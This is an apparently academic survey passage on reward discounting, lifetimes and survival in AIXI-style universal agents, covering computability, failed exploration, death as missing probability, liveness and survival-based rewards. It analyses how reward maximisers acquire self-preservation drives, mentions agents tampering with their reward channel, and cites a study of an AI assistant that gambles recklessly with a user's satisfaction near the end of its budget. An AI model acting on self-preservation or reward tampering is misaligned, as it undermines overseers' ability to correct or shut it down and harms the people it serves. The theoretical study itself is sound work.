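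Hutter was uneasy about building any such limit into the model and preferred what he calls the universal discount, $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $t$. Most large numbers get very little weight because they have no short program, but a few, such as $2^{1000}$, do have one, so the agent still gives noticeable weight to some extremely distant steps. Its horizon grows faster than any computable function of its age. Scaling down the rewards in an environment can still reproduce the effect of a more short-sighted discount. The choice of reference machine matters again here, because $K$ depends on it.

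To compare these schemes, the table lists the most unpaid work an agent at step 100 would accept in return for doubled reward afterwards.

| Weighting | Weight of step $t$ | Unpaid steps accepted at step 100 | Time-consistent? | What somebody must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 | 1 up to step 1,000, then 0 | 450 | Yes | The last step |
| Sliding window of 100 | 1 for the next 100 steps, then 0 | 49 | No | The length of the window |
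| Geometric | $0.99^t$ | 68 | Yes | $\gamma$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 99 | Yes | The exponent and the start of the clock |
| Nearly harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | About 9,900 | Yes | The rate of decay and the start of the clock |
| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | Depends on the machine | Yes | The reference machine |

### Unlimited lifetimes and average reward

Another way to get rid of $m$ is to let it grow without limit. Hutter's holiday example, in which $s$ steps of unpaid work buy $s^2$ steps of reward, shows what can go wrong. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, the agent does best to work once, for the $s$ that satisfies

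$$s+s^2=m,\qquad\text{total reward}=s^2.$$

This is why a lifetime of 110 days meant 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. Splitting the work up would be worse, since repeatedly working for two days and resting for four earns only 72 days of holiday. As the lifetime increases, the share of time the agent spends on holiday approaches 100%.

With an unlimited lifetime, however, the agent never takes the holiday. One more step of work would always earn a longer holiday, so it works for ever and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result. Better learning wouldn't help, because the agent already knows the rules. Hutter calls the problem "Immortal agents are lazy", a name that better fits the stopping game, where an agent with an unlimited lifetime never acts. A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.99$ avoids this problem. Its best plan is to work for 11 steps, rest for 121 and then start again.

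Average reward looks like a compromise. The agent maximises the limit of $(r_k+\dots+r_m)/(m-k+1)$ as $m$ goes to infinity, which stays finite and gives every step equal weight. It handles the crusher better than any of the discounts do, because destruction, however late, reduces the long-run average from 0.5 to 0, and no one-off reward can make up for that.

But the long-run average ignores one-off losses as well as one-off rewards. An agent that idles for a billion steps before starting work has the same long-run average as one that starts immediately. Sometimes the long-run average does not exist. If rewards come in blocks that double in length, with one step of reward 1, two of reward 0, four of reward 1, eight of reward 0 and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

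Hutter compares the average reward from the start with the discounted value of the future as the agent gets older. He proves that if both converge, they converge to the same limit, for any reward sequence and any discount whose weights have a finite sum and never increase. This helps defenders of the model because a long-lived agent's final score may not depend on the discount.

The condition is restrictive, though. If stretches of reward 1 and reward 0 alternate and each is one step longer than the last, the average settles at one half. The geometric value never settles, because it is close to 1 at the start of a long rewarded stretch and close to 0 at the start of a long unrewarded one. The theorem also compares two scores for the same sequence of rewards, but agents with different discounts may choose different actions and so receive different sequences.

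### The computability of an infinite horizon

A fixed lifetime appears to have one technical advantage, because each program in AIXI's prior has to run for only finitely many steps. A commenter on the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* guessed that Hutter chose it for this reason, since an endless sum would make AIXI "doubly uncomputable". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, work out how much harder the endless sum is to compute.

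Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. At the first level, a program finishes with the right answer. Problems at the second level are called limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Beyond this level, even endless guessing is not enough without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

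The table gives the lowest level at which they prove each version of AIXI can be placed.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Discounted, unlimited lifetime, original formula | 4 | 3 |
| Discounted, unlimited lifetime, corrected formula | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality adds a level of incomputability because two actions may be equally good, and no finite calculation can confirm that their values are exactly equal. An agent that accepts a small margin of error does not have to check for ties.

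The extra level for an unlimited lifetime comes from a flaw in the original formula. AIXI's universal prior is a semimeasure, which allows for environments that stop producing percepts, but the original formula counts a reward only if the history containing it continues for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 before the environment ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01 in an environment that continues for ever with no further reward. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. To value any reward, the agent would have to know that the program producing the reward will never stop, which makes the problem so hard.

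The corrected formula counts each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Since rewards are never negative, further computation can only raise the estimated total, and the estimate converges. Leike and Hutter prove this for any discount whose weights have a finite sum and can be approximated from below by a program, including the universal discount. A nearly optimal agent is computable in the ordinary sense if it knows its environment, the environment never ends and the discount is computable, because the agent can ignore all later rewards once their remaining weight is small enough.

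Computability is therefore not an argument for a fixed lifetime. The flaw in the original formula is also relevant to the debate about survival, because it accidentally made survival so important that a reward counted for nothing if the agent did not survive afterwards.

### Why a better horizon may not be enough for learning

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that it would eventually do as well, on average, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

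A small example shows the effect of the discount. The prior comes from a case in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), and the rewards are added for illustration. At each step, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or press a button. Pressing the button gives no reward before some unknown step $i$, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the button never working, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible starting step $i$, counting from 0.

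Suppose the agent presses the button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever work is now 1 in 103. With $\gamma=0.9$, a working button would be worth at most 5 units of extra reward, so pressing again has an expected gain of less than 0.05 and an almost certain loss of 0.5. The agent therefore never presses the button again. If the button starts working at step 500, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on.

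A larger $\gamma$ postpones this point. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the agent gives up for good if a press fails at about step 1,000 or later. In this example, the nearly harmonic weights $1/(t\ln^2t)$ solve the problem. The chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to the agent's age, but the value of its future grows slightly faster than its age, so another press is always worthwhile at some later step.

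Orseau proves in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that this fix does not work in general. A horizon function sets how far ahead the agent looks at each step, and it is computable if a program can calculate it. Even when a computable horizon function makes AIXI look further and further ahead, AIXI fails to learn to act optimally in some environments. Orseau adds that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational one. Given its prior and its reward weights, AIXI is right to stop exploring, so even an observer who knows that the button works could not fault its reasoning.

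The universal discount lies outside the class in the title, since its horizon outgrows every computable function. It is unclear whether this is an advantage. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that learns to act optimally in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. The paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon could do this, because the span that matters to the agent may grow faster than its knowledge of what happens over such long spans. Similarly, Kim and Lee can extend the guarantee for their agent AIQI beyond geometric discounting, but only to time-consistent discounts that decay faster, which also have bounded horizons.

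A bounded horizon makes the strongest learning guarantees possible, but however long it is, some tasks need a longer one. An unbounded horizon covers those tasks but may make the guarantees impossible. The evidence that it rules out the guarantees is weaker, because it rests partly on an unproved suspicion.

Extra exploration helps more than a change of discount. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one candidate environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds exploration aimed at gaining information, and obtains an agent that is both weakly asymptotically optimal and limit computable. These agents explore more than the expected discounted reward justifies,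 so this solution changes more than how rewards are weighted over time. But the 2020 paper on curiosity argues that exploration is fundamentally dangerous, and that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is doomed.

### Objections that no discount can meet

A better discount answers the complaint about the last step. Geometric weights and weights that decay more slowly all stop the agent from accepting immediate destruction for an extra 0.01 of reward, without making it change its plans as time passes. Weights that depend on the agent's age also answer, at least partly, the complaint that no single time scale suits every task.

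Distant destruction is a harder case. If an infinite series of weights has a finite sum, the weight that remains after step $k+n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the agent will accept destruction in exchange for any gain now, however small, if the destruction comes late enough. Maximising average reward avoids this only by ignoring every finite gain and loss. A defender of the model can reasonably reply that this is a time preference, and that people make similar trades with their health. But the defender then concedes that survival matters to such an agent only through the rewards it makes possible.

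Reading $\gamma$ as a chance of survival does not change this, because $\gamma$ is a constant. A robot that recharges its battery is more likely to survive than one that doesn't, but both have the same $\gamma$. The designer can instead model the battery as part of the environment, where the robot's actions affect it, so that the robot loses its future rewards if the battery runs flat. Critics who want survival to matter in its own right replace the sum of rewards with the probability of surviving.

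Discounting does not address the remaining objections. The weights multiply whatever numbers arrive through the reward channel, so a reward of 1 that the agent gets by tampering with the channel counts as much as a reward of 1 that it gets by doing its task at the same step. The weights also don't depend on whether the agent's program is still intact. Time consistency does not protect the objective either, because someone could rewire the courier robot's reward at step 500 to favour avoiding offices instead of visiting them without changing any of the weights.

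## Survival as a means to reward and as the goal itself

A delivery machine earns a reward of 0.5 per step and has a 2% chance of breaking down permanently at the end of each step. On average, it lasts 50 steps and earns 25. If it drives more slowly, it earns only 0.45 per step, but the chance of a breakdown falls to 1%, so on average it lasts 100 steps and earns 45. A machine that maximises its expected total reward therefore drives slowly, even though its reward includes no penalty for breaking down. If driving slowly reduced the risk only to 1.9%, the expected total would be about 23.7, and the machine would drive fast.

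This is the simplest case for treating survival as a means to reward. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, builds it into the objective of a machine that has a single life and may not know its length in advance. At each step $t$ the machine maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r_\tau\Bigr],$$

where $T$ is the last step of its life. Because $T$ is inside the expectation, it can depend on what the machine does. In a survey titled *2006* (2006), Schmidhuber gives a learning robot nearly the same objective and points out that it implicitly covers the robot's remaining lifespan and the chance to extend it.

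When the lifespan is uncertain, an agent's chance of survival can depend on its plan, which the constant discount $\gamma$ does not allow. A reward maximiser therefore looks after its battery, motors or code whenever doing so increases its expected reward. The delivery machine no longer accepts an extra 0.01 in return for being crushed at the next step, whatever the date, because it would lose about 45 units of future reward.

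The result depends on the rewards being positive and on adding them up. Schmidhuber allows other objectives, such as the reward per unit of time. By that measure, driving fast scores 0.5 and driving slowly scores 0.45, so the machine drives fast and survives half as long.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI already has something like an uncertain lifespan, although Hutter did not put it there for that purpose. Its universal prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

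$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

Here $\nu$ is the semimeasure, $h$ the history, $a$ the action and $e$ a possible percept. Suppose an agent climbs a playground slide and expects to find it dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.2. The missing 0.1 is its chance of dying on the way up. Treating the missing probability as death suits the model because an agent following a policy needs a new percept before it can choose its next action. If none arrives, it never acts again.

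A more familiar way to model death is to add a state that the agent can never leave, where it always receives the same percept and reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. If climbing leads to the dry slide, worth 1, with probability 0.7, to the wet slide, worth 0.2, with probability 0.2, and to death with probability 0.1, its value in the first model is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second model adds 0.1 × 0, so the value is still 0.74. A designer who doesn't mention death therefore unintentionally gives it a value of 0.

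If an agent receives a reward of 0 at every step after it dies, the other rewards determine how bad death is. If they lie between 0 and 1, no reward is worse than 0, and an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some other action has a positive value. If all the other rewards are negative, 0 is better than any reward the agent can get while alive, and it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

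### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an agent can either live for ten more steps at a reward of −0.1 each, or die at once. Living is worth −1 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. If we add 1 to every reward, living is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to live.

With a fixed lifetime, adding the same constant to the rewards does not affect the choice, because a dead agent still receives rewards until step 10 and the constant raises those too.

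| | Live for ten steps | Die at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards stop at death | −1 | 0 | Die |
| Rewards stop at death, 1 added | 9 | 0 | Live |
| Fixed ten steps | −1 | 0 | Die |
| Fixed ten steps, 1 added | 9 | 10 | Die |

With a fixed number of steps, as in the last two rows, a designer could safely add a constant to the courier robot's running scores. If death can end the sum early, adding a constant rewards the agent for each step it stays alive.

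AIXI's drive to preserve itself therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice, since Hutter could have chosen rewards between −1 and 0 as easily as between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards so that an agent might destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to die would be a significant design challenge.

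Defenders of the reward model can easily reply by adding an explicit death state, choosing its reward, and shifting that reward together with all the others. The agent's choices then stay the same under any shift. But somebody still has to decide how bad death is compared with everything else, and the theory of reward maximisation does not settle that.

### Why the agent grows more confident of surviving

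AIXI has to estimate the risks it faces, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely. Both produce the same percepts, but in one the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and in the other it cannot die. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, so after 20 steps the odds are $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12 to 1. The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has then fallen from 5% to about 1%, even though the risk is still 10% if it is in the dangerous world.

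Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare a risky environment with a safe copy, which spreads the missing probability over the possible percepts in proportion. The agent's belief in the risky version, relative to the safe copy, never rises and falls whenever the agent survives a risk. For AIXI, the estimated chance of death along the path it follows tends to zero. (With a constant 10% risk almost no agent lives long enough for this limit to matter, but its confidence grows from the first step.)

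The inference is sound by Bayesian standards. If someone divided a large number of agents equally between the two worlds, about 89% of those still alive after 20 steps would be in the safe one. The problem arises only for the survivors in the dangerous world, who may now take risks that an informed agent would refuse. So the caution that Schmidhuber's objective predicts can wear off, because an agent that has survived a danger many times will do less to avoid it the next time.

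This confidence extends only to actions the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff to certain death, and that never jumps. The agent is equally likely to survive on safe ground whether or not the cliff is deadly, so it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving there. It can therefore come to expect to live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it.

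### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of dying. On this interpretation, some percept will arrive, but the agent has no idea which. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of dying. No algorithm can exclude every program that stops producing percepts, so the universal prior includes such programs, and one of them may be a poor model of a world that carries on.

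Take a single step on which the agent can receive a reward of 1 or 0.5 and nothing else. Its model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, with 0.1 missing. The true probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.6 and 0.4, or anything in between. Specialists call such a collection of probability distributions a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter value an action with the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility $f$ is

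$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

The formula adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the utility is at least $b$. In the example, the agent is certain of at least 0.5, because every possible percept gives at least that much reward. It assigns a probability of only 0.6 to anything higher. The value is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. This is also the lowest expected reward in the credal set, so the Choquet integral is a worst-case rule.

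A third option is normalisation, which scales the known probabilities up until they add to 1. The table compares all three options before and after 1 is subtracted from both rewards.

| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Value | Value after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Normalisation | 0.83 | −0.17 |

Subtracting 1 lowers the second and third values by exactly 1, but the first by only 0.9. This is why the choice between life and death reversed in the earlier example. If the missing probability means ignorance, adding a constant to every reward cannot change what the agent does.

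Under AIXI's usual convention, the death and ignorance interpretations lead to the same behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral equals the standard value. The worst that can follow a gap in the agent's predictions is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death.

The two come apart when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 pays 1 and is safe, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The weights of successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the interaction ends in death, always choosing action 2 is worth

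$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\cdot2+\dots=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe. With the Choquet integral, the worst that can follow an apparent ending is a reward of 1 per step. Choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the gamble every time.

The ignorance interpretation removes death from the model, since the agent keeps receiving rewards in every history it considers. This is a drawback for studying survival, but the interpretation may still be the better account of programs that merely fail to predict. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, so a well-founded normalisation might do better. They also show how to assign a utility to histories that stop, which lets a designer state the value of death explicitly. In its most general form, such a utility cannot be written as a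 Choquet integral.

### A budget that can run out

In many practical cases, an agent's rewards are also its means of survival. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the process ends and the agent earns nothing more. The agent can't lose more than its remaining budget $b$, so a reward of $R$ counts as $\max(-b, R)$.

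In the main example, an AI assistant helps a person with a problem, and the budget is the person's remaining satisfaction. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

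The moderate answer is best for the person, but the assistant gives the extreme one because it will not be there to bear the rest of the loss. Increasing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 would not change the last column. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the person has to make a safer reply more rewarding instead, and that this is not always possible.

Under fairly general conditions, an agent with a long future ahead and a low budget picks the action that makes it most likely to survive, even if another action has a higher expected reward. If the agent's budget is large enough to absorb any run of losses, it ignores survival and maximises expected reward.

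A simple coin game shows both effects. A player starts with \$1. A silver coin always pays \$1, and a golden coin wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of \$6.88, compared with \$6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start, because it guarantees \$11 if the player sticks with it, while gold has an even chance of ending the game at once. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried both versions on several language models. Three reasoning models chose gold in the short game when they had time to think, and silver in the long one. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

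The analysis assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. Under those assumptions, an agent that values its life only for future reward becomes reckless when little time is left, which qualifies the case for treating survival as a means. The time left again depends on a horizon someone has set.

### The probability of lasting for ever

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers reverse the relation between reward and survival. They start from Hutter's admission that the lifetime $m$ is an arbitrary choice. They give the agent states to avoid, which they call repellors, instead of a goal to reach. They score an action by the probability that the agent will then avoid those states forever, and call this probability liveness. Reward matters only as long as it helps the agent stay away from a repellor.

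Liveness can be defined without a last step or a discount, because the chance of lasting $n$ steps can only fall as $n$ grows and so converges to a limit between 0 and 1. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, some policy achieves the highest possible liveness. For goals that an agent has to reach, a best policy may not exist. In Hutter's stopping game, for example, waiting always increases the reward, so an agent with an unlimited lifetime has no best policy.

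Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game that John Conway introduced in 1982. An angel stands on an infinite grid and on each turn jumps to a square at most $k$ squares away, counting diagonal moves as one. A devil then deletes any one square that the angel isn't standing on. The angel can jump over deleted squares but not land on them. The devil wins if it traps the angel, and the angel wins by moving for ever. With $k=1$ the devil can always win. It took 25 years to show that the angel can win with $k=2$. The angel has a precise objective even though it has no particular square to reach.

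Where chance is involved, they turn to ruin theory, the mathematics of whether an insurance company will run out of money. Premiums come in at a constant rate $c$. Claims arrive at random, $\mu$ per unit of time on average, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. For a company that starts with capital $u$, the probability of ever being ruined is

$$\psi(u)=\frac{\mu}{c\lambda}\,e^{(\mu/c-\lambda)u}.$$

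If $c=0.2$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda=5$, claims cost an average of 0.1 per unit of time, half of what the premiums bring in. A company with starting capital $u$ is then ruined with probability $0.5\,e^{-2.5u}$, which is about 4.1% for capital 1 and 0.34% for capital 2. Doubling the capital from 1 to 2 therefore raises the company's liveness from 95.9% to 99.7%. Indefinite survival is possible because a company that gets through its early years tends to build up reserves, and the risk of ruin falls quickly enough as they grow.

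The second unit of capital raises liveness by almost 4 percentage points, but a third would add only about 0.3. A company that cared only about liveness would therefore soon have little reason to accumulate more capital.

A strategy that is cautious in the ordinary sense can lead to ruin by this measure. Zimmermann and colleagues simulate a company over 302 months, from 1990 to 2015, that keeps its capital either in cash without interest or in the German stock index. Premiums and claims are the same in both cases. Cash does better at first, but the company holding it is ruined in month 273, while the one holding stocks survives. This is one run with one set of historical prices, so it is weak evidence about stocks. The cash strategy would have failed eventually in any case, since average claims were 0.02 a month and premiums only 0.01.

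### Where liveness gives no guidance

Liveness stops being useful if some risk never goes away. Suppose a careful robot has a one-in-a-million chance of destruction at every step, and a careless one has a one-in-ten chance. Neither lasts for ever, so both have a liveness of 0, although the careful robot can expect to live 100,000 times as long. To tell them apart, a designer would have to compare their chances of surviving to a chosen date, or their expected lifespans. Choosing a date brings back the arbitrary number that liveness was supposed to remove.

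A more common objection is that survival alone gives an agent no reason to do anything that doesn't help it survive. The courier robot can stay at its charging point or deliver its parcels. If both are perfectly safe, liveness ranks them equally. If the deliveries add the slightest risk, the robot stays at the charging point, and few people would call it more intelligent for doing so.

Zimmermann and colleagues accept this limit. They don't claim that every agent should aim to avoid repellors, and they want negative goals to be seen as "complementing, not replacing positive goals". The two are hard to combine. If survival always comes first and reward only breaks ties, the robot still refuses any added risk, like the factory that puts safety first. Requiring only a minimum level of liveness would be less strict. If the insurer had to keep its liveness at 95% or above, it would need capital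 of about 0.92, so with capital 1 it could spend 0.08 on other things. But somebody has to choose the 95%, and the positive goal still needs its own horizon or discount.

They also use liveness to compare agents across many environments. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its liveness and the highest liveness that any agent in the family achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. Suppose one specialist has a liveness of 0.99 in a desert and 0.20 in a swamp, another has 0.30 and 0.95, and a generalist has 0.90 and 0.85. Their largest losses are 0.75, 0.69 and 0.10, so the generalist is the Gödel agent. Since liveness is a probability, these losses stay finite even with infinitely many environments.

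This ranking does not use AIXI's universal prior, so it does not require choosing a reference machine. However, it depends on which environments the family contains. Suppose the family includes a life-and-death version of Hutter's two worlds, in which the first action determines the entire outcome. Every agent in this framework is deterministic, so each has a loss of 1 in one of the two worlds, and all agents rank equally.

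### Turning survival back into a reward

If survival is the goal, a reward signal may still be able to express it. Survival up to step $m$ is easy to express, because the environment can reward it at the last step.

Liveness can also be expressed as a total reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 when it dies and 0 at every other step, with no discount. At most one reward is nonzero, so the infinite sum converges, and its expected value is minus the probability of ever dying. For the insurer with capital 1, it is −0.041. Maximising this expected value is the same as maximising liveness. The designer must include death as an explicit event, because a semimeasure would give it a value of 0, the same as living on. So a goal of pure survival does not by itself require a different mathematical kind of objective.

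Like any score paid out at the end, these rewards come too late to be of much use to a learner. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives one that gives feedback at every step. Let $p_t$ be the probability of surviving from step $t$ to the next, given the agent's current state. The chance of surviving a particular course of events is the product of these probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

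$$\log(p_0\,p_1\cdots p_{T-1})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p_t .$$

Yoshida therefore sets the reward at step $t$ to $\log p_t$. A state where survival is certain gives a reward of 0, and a state with a 50% chance of survival gives about −0.69.

The match is not exact when a policy can lead to several courses of events. The agent maximises the average of the logarithms, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Yoshida accordingly describes the reward objective as a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. (Active inference, a theory that starts from an organism's persistence, uses bounds of the same family.)

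The gap can change the agent's choice. Suppose plan A always leads to a 40% chance of survival, while plan B is equally likely to lead to a 90% chance or a 10% chance. Plan B gives a higher overall chance of survival, 50%, but its expected reward is about −1.20, compared with −0.92 for plan A, so Yoshida's agent picks A.

All of these rewards are zero or negative, so the number of steps in the sum matters again. The derivation counts all $T$ steps in every course of events, so dying early doesn't shorten the sum. If the sum stopped at death instead, an agent with a constant 10% risk of dying per step would score about −1.05 over its life, and one with a 1% risk would score about −1.01, even though it would live ten times as long.

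Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine squares containing food and poison. The agent's battery runs from 0 to 100, losing 1 at each step and gaining 5 from food. Survival is most likely at 60, so too little or too much charge is dangerous. Poison halves the chance of survival. The agent does not know beforehand which object is food. With no reward other than $\log p_t$, it learned to keep the battery near 60, eat the food and avoid the poison. An agent that acted at random could not survive more than 25 steps.

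The test is small, and it gives the agent two advantages. The agent's reward is the true survival probability, which a real robot would have to estimate. The agent also starts a new life after every death, over thousands of rounds, whereas AIXI has only one life and cannot learn from its own death. Yoshida suggests that evolution may supply the survival probability. An animal would then inherit its sense of danger from ancestors that survived, rather than having to learn it by dying.

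## The view that goals form together with the agent

Some critics of Hutter's model conclude that a theory that begins with a finished agent and a score to maximise, even if the score is survival, leaves out the process that produced both. An animal that inherits its sense of danger, for example, had no designer to specify its objective. Its body and the boundary between it and its surroundings also formed gradually.

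In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise three assumptions in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The first is that a boundary between agent and environment already exists and determines what can pass between them. The second is that the agent has a clear goal from the start, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas think that working out which problem to solve is already a form of intelligence. The third is that the environment's possible responses are fixed in advance, which they consider a poor description of a world full of other agents whose goals are still forming.

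Weinbaum and Veitas call the idea of a universal goal absurd, since any action that serves some goals works against others. An agent that gives equal weight to keeping a lamp lit and keeping it dark, for example, has no reason to touch the switch. This is a problem for a defender of AIXI who might try to average over goals, as AIXI averages over all computable environments when its own is unknown. But the argument works only against an agent that has no signal of which goal applies. It is weaker against Legg and Hutter's own measure, where the rewards provide that signal.

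### How an individual forms

Weinbaum and Veitas take their alternative from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. Their example is two people arguing. Suppose two neighbours have to turn a strip of waste ground into a shared garden, and one wants vegetables while the other wants a pond.

The process starts with an incompatibility, since the neighbours must act together but want different things. This tension drives them to argue, each trying to persuade the other. While they argue, the situation is metastable, meaning that it holds for now but could still move towards agreement or collapse. Then they agree on a path down the middle. The path rules out a large pond but makes a bed on each side a natural choice. The layout thus limits what they can propose next, and their next agreement will change the layout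 again. Weinbaum and Veitas call this alternation of structure and action transduction. After many rounds, the neighbours have a gardening partnership, with routines and aims that neither had at the start. Some quarrels remain, and they may later transform the partnership or end it.

Weinbaum and Veitas also describe the process more abstractly, as a network of elements that affect one another. By chance, some elements affect each other more than they affect the rest, and they form a cluster with a faint boundary. The boundary sharpens if interactions within the cluster make further ones more likely. In a crowd that speaks several languages, for example, people soon stop approaching those they can't understand, and language groups form without anyone planning them. A cluster becomes a more lasting individual when its processes keep one another going. Even then, it can gain and lose parts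 until it is radically different.

Values can form in the same way. Traders in a large market may at first buy and sell the same good at very different prices. As news of these trades spreads, the prices converge, and the market price then guides what everyone does, although no trader was aiming for it.

This view differs from the proposal to score agents by their survival. In the enactive approach, a related school of cognitive science, a living system generates its own values, but they all derive from preserving its identity. Weinbaum and Veitas don't take even that value as given, because individuation begins before there is any identity to preserve.

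### Values without a utility function

Natural evolution is their most significant example of a process that produces agents without starting from a defined problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how evolution could produce values. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, and natural selection removes those that regularly choose badly. Organisms that can reject a bad option before it kills them have an advantage. When an animal spits out a bitter berry to avoid the risk of poison, its sense of taste does the selecting in advance, in place of natural selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors.

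Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the thorn bush. Each selector handles its own part of the problem on its own time scale, and Heylighen stresses that nothing combines their evaluations into a single utility.

This is a claim about mechanism, but reward maximisation can be defended as a description of behaviour alone. If an animal's choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some score, even if no part of its brain computes that score. To rule out such a score, Heylighen would need evidence about choices, such as an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

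He also argues that maximising a realistic utility function is impossible. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider about $4\times10^{88}$ sequences. Real agents avoid considering them all because their values guide their attention, so he thinks knowledge and values must evolve together. This is a good argument against AIXI as a description of real minds, but Hutter never claimed that anyone could run AIXI. The argument does not rule out approximate maximisers, since chess programs play well by searching a small part of the tree and estimating the rest.

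Heylighen concludes that language models, which do not maintain themselves, have no intrinsic motivation for self-preservation. Even if he is right, a system can protect itself without such a motivation. The delivery machine had no evolved drive, but it drove slowly because it would lose future rewards if it broke down.

### Following precedent

A model called ACI turns the idea that goals come from an agent's past into an algorithm. Its starting point is a precedent, a history in which everything the agent did was right. Let $J(w)$ be 1 if a possible course of events $w$ is right throughout, and 0 otherwise. The utility of a $w$ that continues the precedent $h^*$ is the probability that it is right:

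$$U_{h^*}(w)=P\bigl(J(w)=1\mid w,h^*\bigr).$$

The agent's goal for any future step is the continuation with the highest utility. To find it, the agent uses Solomonoff's method of prediction, which also supplies AIXI's prior, and looks for the most probable continuation of the precedent.

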